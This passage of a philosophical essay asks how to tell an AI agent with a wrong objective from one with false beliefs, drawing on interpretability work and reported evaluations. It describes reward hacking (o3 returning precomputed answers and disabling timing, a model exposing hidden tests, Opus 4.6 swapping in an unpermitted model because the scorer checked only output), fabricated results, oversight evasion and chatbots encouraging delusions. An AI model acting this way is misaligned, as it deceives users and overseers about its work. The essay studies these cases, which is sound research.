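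They treat behaviour as the product of a *reward function*, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A *policy* specifies what the agent would do in every situation. They prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is very short, because one can choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives.

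This ambiguity is worse than the earlier one, where multiplying every reward by ten didn't change the best course of action, because here the reward function could be anything. Even the mistaken agent's record is compatible with its wanting to ship broken software and being extremely bad at it. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the policy already specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including after seeing twenty patches.

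Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out that description. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the reward function and planner. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be, such as that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy, or that it wants to do exactly what it does. One can also reverse any sensible explanation by negating the reward function and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This produces the same behaviour and makes the program hardly any longer.

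They also argue that sensible explanations of human behaviour are probably more complex than the absurd ones, though they don't prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what these people want would have to include the size of each such bias. The argument is less convincing for a simple artificial agent, since we described the callous agent in one line of a table. But the trick of reversing both reward and planner works on simple agents too.

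The solution is to make what they call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. Our test with the patches needs only three modest ones: the agent learns from results, tends to do what it expects to serve its goals, and isn't faking its behaviour for observers. The first two are reasonable for a system that has learned to do many different tasks well. The third is harder to justify for a system that can tell when engineers are testing it.

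### What the agent says

We could ask each agent how likely the patch is to work. If both answer honestly, the callous agent will say 0.2 and the mistaken one 5/9. But the callous agent has a reason to lie, because an honest answer would reveal that it knew the patch would probably fail.

Rewarding accurate answers may not help, even if the agent has no wish to deceive. Suppose engineers score its forecasts by a rule under which an ordinary agent does best by reporting the probability it believes. If the callous agent discounts this score in the broken state, as it discounts everything else there, it will do best by reporting 5/9. Baccelli notes that state-dependent utility causes problems for scoring rules in general.

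Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that this reasoning often misrepresents why the model gave its answer and probably leaves out many of the relevant beliefs and goals. It can still be useful evidence against a favourable interpretation. If an agent writes that a patch will probably fail and then ships it, we have some reason to doubt that overconfidence was the cause.

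### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which an agent's internal workings might reveal goals that its behaviour doesn't. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, so they will compare cards and the better hand will win the money. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, judging by his confidence, that she will probably lose. She would make the same decision with either of these opposite goals.

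If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when that chance was high or when it was low. But we would need to know that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning. This is even harder to find out in a neural network, which has no such labels.

Chalmers calls the attempt to find beliefs, desires and similar states in a system's internal workings *propositional interpretability*. A system that is representing a war may believe that one has begun or may have the goal of starting one, so finding the representation doesn't show which state the system is in. He would like researchers to build a "thought log" that records each belief and goal as it arises, with a probability where appropriate. With a reliable log, researchers could immediately distinguish the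 callous agent from the mistaken one.

Existing methods are better at finding something like beliefs. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers altered part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. If engineers could edit the mistaken agent's probability this way, they could correct its belief without relying on its ability to learn. But such edits can be incomplete. The altered model still didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. If the mistaken agent went on shipping after such an edit, the old belief might still be the cause.

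Chalmers thinks it is less clear how to extend these methods to goals and probabilities. Researchers later found a preference vector in Gemma and Qwen that represents how favourable a task is to the model. This vector may not separate goals from probabilities, because a signal that shipping is favourable might already combine how likely the patch is to work with how much a failure matters.

Some systems may store only a single number that combines belief and desire. The office robot has one for pushing litter under the rug, and a patch-shipping agent built like it would have one for shipping. If the agent's reward function had scored broken patches at −5 but 5/9 of its training patches had worked, the number would be about +3.3. If the reward function had scored them at −1 and one patch in five had worked, it would be about +1.2. Neither system contains a separate belief about the patch and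 a separate desire about users. We can still say which part of the training went wrong, which is the sample of patches in the first case and the reward function in the second. More training on representative patches would lower the first number to about −2 and leave the second unchanged.

Even when we can read a probability from a system's internal activity, the system may not be using it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that decoding shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the system uses it, researchers have to change it and see whether the system's behavior changes. For instance, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activity makes the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

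Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that such methods may not distinguish believing something from *accepting* it. To accept something is to treat it as settled for practical purposes. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it, and an agent might accept that a patch works because a deadline is near. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. They therefore want researchers to study how a system behaves in many different situations first, and to interpret its internal states in that light.

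They are right that a probability read from a system's activity can't by itself distinguish a wrong objective from a false belief. Behaviour can't either, as the callous and mistaken agents show, so it makes sense to combine the two. Engineers could make the consequences of a broken patch ten times worse without changing the evidence about whether it works. An internal state that represents the probability that the patch works should stay the same. If it changed, it would probably represent acceptance, or some mixture of probability and value. Engineers could then keep the consequences fixed and supply new evidence, to check that the state changed as a probability should.

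### Where a cognitivist would draw the line

So far we have treated the callous agent as having accurate beliefs and a wrong objective. A non-cognitivist about desire can accept that description. A cognitivist will say that the callous agent is also mistaken, but about value rather than the patch. On Gregory's view, it believes it has only one-fifth as much reason to avoid the harm as it really has. Telling a wrong objective from a false belief then means telling a false evaluative belief from a false factual one.

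Suppose an agent knows that the patch has a 0.2 chance of working but is unsure about ethics. It is 20 per cent confident that outcomes in the broken state matter as much as they really do, and 80 per cent confident that they don't matter at all. If desire follows expected goodness, as Broome holds and Lewis's proof allows, the agent will value shipping a broken patch at 0.2 × (−5) = −1, and choose as the callous agent does. Learning how often patches work won't change its behaviour, but a good argument that harm to users matters might. A cognitivist of Gregory's kind would therefore correct an agent's beliefs about the patches first, and then give it reasons to care about the users. If desires are appearances of value, the second step could fail, since the callous agent, like the paperclip maker, might already know that what it wants is bad.

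Cognitivists also need evidence that an agent sees something as good, apart from the choices they are trying to explain. Friedman and Duede discuss an account on which a system has a desire if it has enough of eight typical features, which they take from Schroeder. One is a disposition to believe that the thing desired is good. Others include dispositions to act and to feel pleasure, and having one's attention drawn to relevant information. On this account, the callous agent could want to ship the patch without believing that shipping it is good. For a cognitivist, though, desiring something requires seeing it as good or as something one has reason to do. If the agent reliably shipped patches, but nothing it said, concluded or represented internally suggested that it saw shipping them in either way, a cognitivist should conclude that it had a drive to ship patches but no desire to.

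## Evidence from AI systems that state a norm and break it

The callous agent that shipped a patch it expected to fail was imaginary, so we could stipulate what it believed. With real language models, the most obvious evidence of belief is what they write. Since 2025, researchers have reported many cases in which a model says that an action is wrong, or that its user doesn't want it, and does it anyway. How closely such a model resembles the smoker depends on whether its words express a belief about what its action will cause, what its user wants, or what it ought to do. Only a model that judges it ought not to act is like someone who wants what she believes to be bad.

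### Skill without the intended goal

Earlier experiments used systems that couldn't say anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

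The reward function here was correct, unlike the office robot's camera, but the training levels didn't show whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the problem. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, it went out of its way to collect every key in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, although half the keys were useless.

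The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, away from the positions its critic rated highest.

The agent isn't overriding any judgement here, though it may look weak-willed, as if it valued the wall but couldn't stop there. The critic only guides the actor's training, and the actor doesn't consult it when choosing a move. The experiment shows that an agent can stay skilled when its target changes, but it gives no sign that this agent knew its designers wanted the coin.

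### Cheating that the model recognises

Language models can usually describe what their users want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, mainly concerns OpenAI's model o3. One task asked o3 to write a fast program to do a calculation. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer so that it could check the program's result. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched for this answer and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

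On a different task, METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It added various instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Even when told that the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

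How often the model cheated varied by task. METR detected cheating in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but on one task from another set, in which the model could read the whole scoring function, it eventually cheated in every run. On some tasks, it reliably said afterwards that its cheating was what the user had wanted.

METR suggests that a model might see the tasks as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge, and thinks o3 could probably tell that the story about scientists was contrived. If so, o3's "no" needn't mean that it thought it was doing anything wrong. Taken literally, the answer expresses only a belief about the user's intentions, and an agent can knowingly act against someone's wishes without thinking it wrong, as a chess player does when she takes her opponent's queen.

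More recent models also cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR wanted to estimate the length of the tasks Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. R&D World reports that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, also acknowledges cases of cheating and of "fabricating research results". Models have sometimes tried to evade oversight too, according to METR's evaluation of Sol and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning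 and collaboration* (2026).

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides better evidence about what models think they are doing. AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. All five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear trend for more capable models to cheat more or less often.

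When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often called it permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. But in some runs, a model wrote in its reasoning about whether an action would count as cheating and then took that action, while in others it refrained after raising the same question.

Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, describes a clearer case from METR's work on rogue deployments, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to log in to an account and use an older model, GPT-3.5, to solve a problem, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the instructions required GPT-3.5, but it found a free model online and used that instead, giving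 as its reason that the scorer checked only the output. A busy employee might have done the same and thought it sensible, although an honest one would have told her manager.

### Working out the best action and not taking it

In all these cases, someone else made the rule that the model broke. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied a model that didn't follow its own calculations. The model had to choose repeatedly between coloured buttons and collect as much reward as possible. Each button paid a varying amount around its own average. To do well, a player has to press buttons that have paid well, but also try ones she knows little about. A standard algorithm gives each button a score:

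score = average reward so far + bonus for having been tried rarely

The player then presses the button with the highest score.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted the model as knowing what to do when its calculation correctly identified the button with the highest score, which happened 87 per cent of the time. But after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

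The model clearly had the relevant information, because the correct answer was in the text it had just written. It is less clear whether it *believed* that it should press the top button, since a model can follow instructions for calculating a score without accepting the result as advice. The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, mostly repeated whichever action was most common in the record of play, even when that action earned little reward. Schmied and colleagues think this tendency comes from learning to predict text. The experiment may also be weak evidence about newer and much larger models.

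### When stated values change with behaviour

Training that changes what a model does may also change what it says is good. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on programming tasks paired with insecure code, and the models became harmful on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff produced it in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by training them on either 6,000 such programming tasks or 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotyping or dangerous advice, and scored the worst of ten answers to each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.39 after the insecure code and to 0.71 after the false trivia.

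The researchers also asked the models to choose between two options, such as avoiding harm or accepting it if it served their goals. The original models never chose the harmful option, whereas the models trained on false trivia chose it about 92 per cent of the time and also rated themselves as much more harmful. Their stated preferences had changed along with their behaviour, so they weren't breaking a norm they still stated, and in this respect they resemble Milton's Satan more than the smoker.

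The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers. In the trivia models, harmful preferences fell to 0.09 and self-rated harmfulness to 0.14, but actual harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models, whose stated preference was to avoid harm but whose answers were still often harmful. Scoring only the worst of ten answers exaggerates this gap but can't explain all of it, because the original models scored 0.07 on the same measure. The retraining seems to have improved the smaller models' self-reports more than their behavior.

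### Chatbots that encourage delusions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think ordinary chatbots already show that knowing what is good doesn't make an AI good. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, they cite news reports of chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, sometimes for hours. The same chatbots readily say that this behaviour is harmful and unethical when asked about it in the abstract. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the chatbots don't encourage delusions simply out of ignorance, and that they may be pursuing some other goal, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat tone in the user's replies.

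This evidence is weaker than METR's, because we can't tell from the reports how often chatbots behave this way, and the chatbot's condemnation and its harmful behaviour usually come from different conversations. A chatbot may also be wrong about the facts, for example by believing that the person it is talking to is writing a novel. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that, six hours into a conversation, a chatbot may in some sense have forgotten what it would say about delusions if asked.

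Another difficulty is that they consider a model's claim to be friendly very little evidence of friendliness, because its developers trained it until it said such things. The same training presumably taught it to say that encouraging delusions is unethical, so that statement is also poor evidence of what the model values. It is better evidence of factual knowledge, because a model that describes how a delusion gets worse can evidently predict what encouragement would do. The chatbots therefore support the claim that an AI can know the consequences of an action and take it anyway, but they don't show that an AI takes an action it judges to be bad.

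Raphaël Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), explains how a model could condemn something without the condemnation affecting what it does. Developers usually want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so they have people rate its answers to prompts, including some that might lead it to misbehave. Millière argues that this teaches the model to respond safely to certain prompts but doesn't enable it to reason about norms. The norms can conflict, as when a user requests dangerous information and the model can't be both helpful and harmless. A hostile user can exploit such a conflict to make the model break one of the norms. Con artists exploit conflicts between norms in people too, but people can stop and think about which norm matters more in the situation.

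On this account, a chatbot that says it is wrong to encourage delusions has learned a good answer to a question about delusions, but it may not have learned anything that would guide it in a long conversation with someone who has one. Millière argues that models that write out their reasoning before answering still have this problem. But AISI's results suggest that norms do sometimes guide what models do, because some models raised the question of cheating in the middle of a task and then didn't cheat.

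### Four explanations

The models in these cases may have misaligned objectives, weak wills, beliefs that change with the context, or no beliefs or desires at all. None of these explanations fits every case equally well.

#### A misaligned objective

If o3 wants a high score and doesn't care how it gets one, we would expect it to cheat even when it knows the user doesn't want it to, and instructions not to cheat to have little effect. Opus 4.6 fits this explanation especially well because, in its reasoning, it treated the scorer's blind spot as an opportunity. The models may still see something good in a high score, so none of this conflicts with the guise of the good.

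But a model that cared only about its score would presumably look for loopholes more often. AISI detected no cheating in more than 85 per cent of runs, though its monitor may have missed some. Perhaps the models also want to follow the rules, and cheat only when the honest solution is hard or the loophole is obvious. METR adds that its tests don't give models any reward, so they must have learned any goal they have in training. This explanation also doesn't fit Gemma, since pressing a button it had calculated to be worse doesn't serve any goal that anyone has identified, though the earlier results on inferring goals from behaviour show that one can always invent an objective that fits the choices.

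#### Weakness of will

A weak-willed model would have to judge that it would be better not to cheat, have some desire not to, and cheat because a stronger desire moved it. Knowing what the user wants isn't enough. AISI's models that considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead come closer, but a model can ask whether something is cheating without concluding that it shouldn't do it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a user who caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, only for it to apologise and cheat again. Models learn to apologise to dissatisfied users whether or not they regret anything, so this may not be weakness of will, even though it resembles a smoker breaking another resolution.

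Gemma's behaviour has the structure of weakness of will as Davidson describes it. His weak-willed person draws her conclusion from only some of her reasons, and Gemma similarly often chose the best of the buttons it had tried, as if the untried ones didn't count. But we have no evidence that a strong desire for the familiar buttons caused this, and Gemma may just have learned to continue a pattern.

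#### Beliefs that change with the context

Perhaps a model, like Gregory's ascetics with their cake, believes that cheating is wrong when someone asks about it, but not while it is working on a task. This is the most natural explanation of the chatbots' behaviour, and it fits some of the cybersecurity results. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of the cases in which it cheated, and that in 40 per cent of Sol's cases the reasoning showed no sign that the action was prohibited. The models may not have considered the rule at that point, though their written reasoning may be incomplete.

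Emergent misalignment also varies with the subject of the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the same narrow training made a model more harmful on some questions than on others, and that the model's internal activity before training could help predict which ones.

A change of belief explains o3's behavior less well, because o3 still planned to cheat when the prompt instructions were not to. It could have thought that exploiting the scorer didn't count as cheating, but when METR asked it ten times about one case, it said that its plan went against the user's intention. Forgetting can't explain Gemma's wrong choice either, because Gemma wrote out its calculation just before choosing.

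#### No beliefs or desires

A sceptic can say that a model's statements and its actions are separate products of training. METR says its tests are probably more like the settings where developers train models to get high scores than those where they train them to follow instructions. A model might therefore have learned to talk like a conscientious assistant in some settings and to exploit scorers in others, without believing or wanting anything. Millière describes alignment purely in terms of behaviour because one might think that moral values require beliefs, desires or self-awareness, which current language models plausibly lack. He also mentions a comparison between models trained only to predict text and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who talks persuasively without caring whether what he says is true. If something similar holds after further training, a model that condemns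 cheating is neither sincere nor lying.

One of METR's programming tasks seems to fit this view. In many runs, the model assumed the answers were available and tried to write code to read them, although there were none. METR suspects training may have instilled this behaviour. But the model may also have had a false belief about where the answers were, like the smoker who looks for cigarettes in an empty drawer.

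The main evidence against the sceptic is that the cheating is flexible. Models find different exploits for different scorers, so assuming that they are trying to get a high score helps us predict what they will do. This is enough for a goal in Dung's undemanding sense. Models' self-descriptions also have some connection to their behaviour. Across the fifteen models that Vaugrante and colleagues compared, those that rated themselves as more harmful generally were more harmful (the rank correlation was 0.79). *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit scorers also began to misbehave in other ways. This would be surprising if cheating were an isolated habit.

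A more modest sceptic could accept that the models have goals but deny that their moral statements express beliefs. This view seems to me to fit the evidence better than the stronger one, and it allows for the models to have misaligned objectives. If it is right, these models don't want what they believe to be bad, because they have no beliefs about what is bad.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

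Researchers could give a model many programming tasks whose scoring code has an obvious loophole. Before each task, they would ask the model whether it *should* use such a loophole, not merely whether the user would want it to. They could then make four changes, one at a time, and compare how often the model cheated.

| | Its own answer appears again just before it acts | It can lock the scoring code before it starts | The loophole no longer raises the score | The prompt's wording changes but not its meaning |
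|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned objective | It keeps cheating | It leaves the code unlocked | It stops | Little effect |
| Weakness of will | It cheats less, but sometimes gives in | It locks the code | It stops, or nearly does | Little effect |
| Beliefs that change with the context | It stops | It locks the code when it has the rule in mind | It stops | A large effect if the new wording brings the rule to mind |
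| No beliefs or desires | Depends on what the text resembles in its training | Depends on the same thing | It may keep using the loophole | Possibly large and haphazard effects |

METR's instructions not to cheat were a rough version of the first change. o3 cheated anyway, which counts against the idea that it had merely forgotten the rule. The lock would be more informative because it could help distinguish a misaligned model from a weak-willed one, both of which may cheat while knowing better. A weak-willed model should be willing to have the loophole closed, just as a smoker who wants to stop may ask a friend to hide her cigarettes. A model that simply wants the score has a reason to leave the loophole open.

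A model might lock the code only because that is what a conscientious assistant would do in a story. To reduce this risk, the researchers could include the lock among the ordinary tools for the task, without drawing attention to it, and have it use up a little of the model's limited working time. They should also make the loophole tempting enough that the model normally uses it, because otherwise locking the code would not be evidence about weakness of will. Even with these precautions, the model might have recognised the test.

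A similar test would work for Gemma. The researchers could let it hand its remaining choices to a program that always presses the button with the highest score. If it did so more often than with a program that presses buttons at random, we would have some reason to think that it accepted its own calculations but had trouble acting on them. If it treated the two programs alike, its calculations probably weren't guiding its choices at all.
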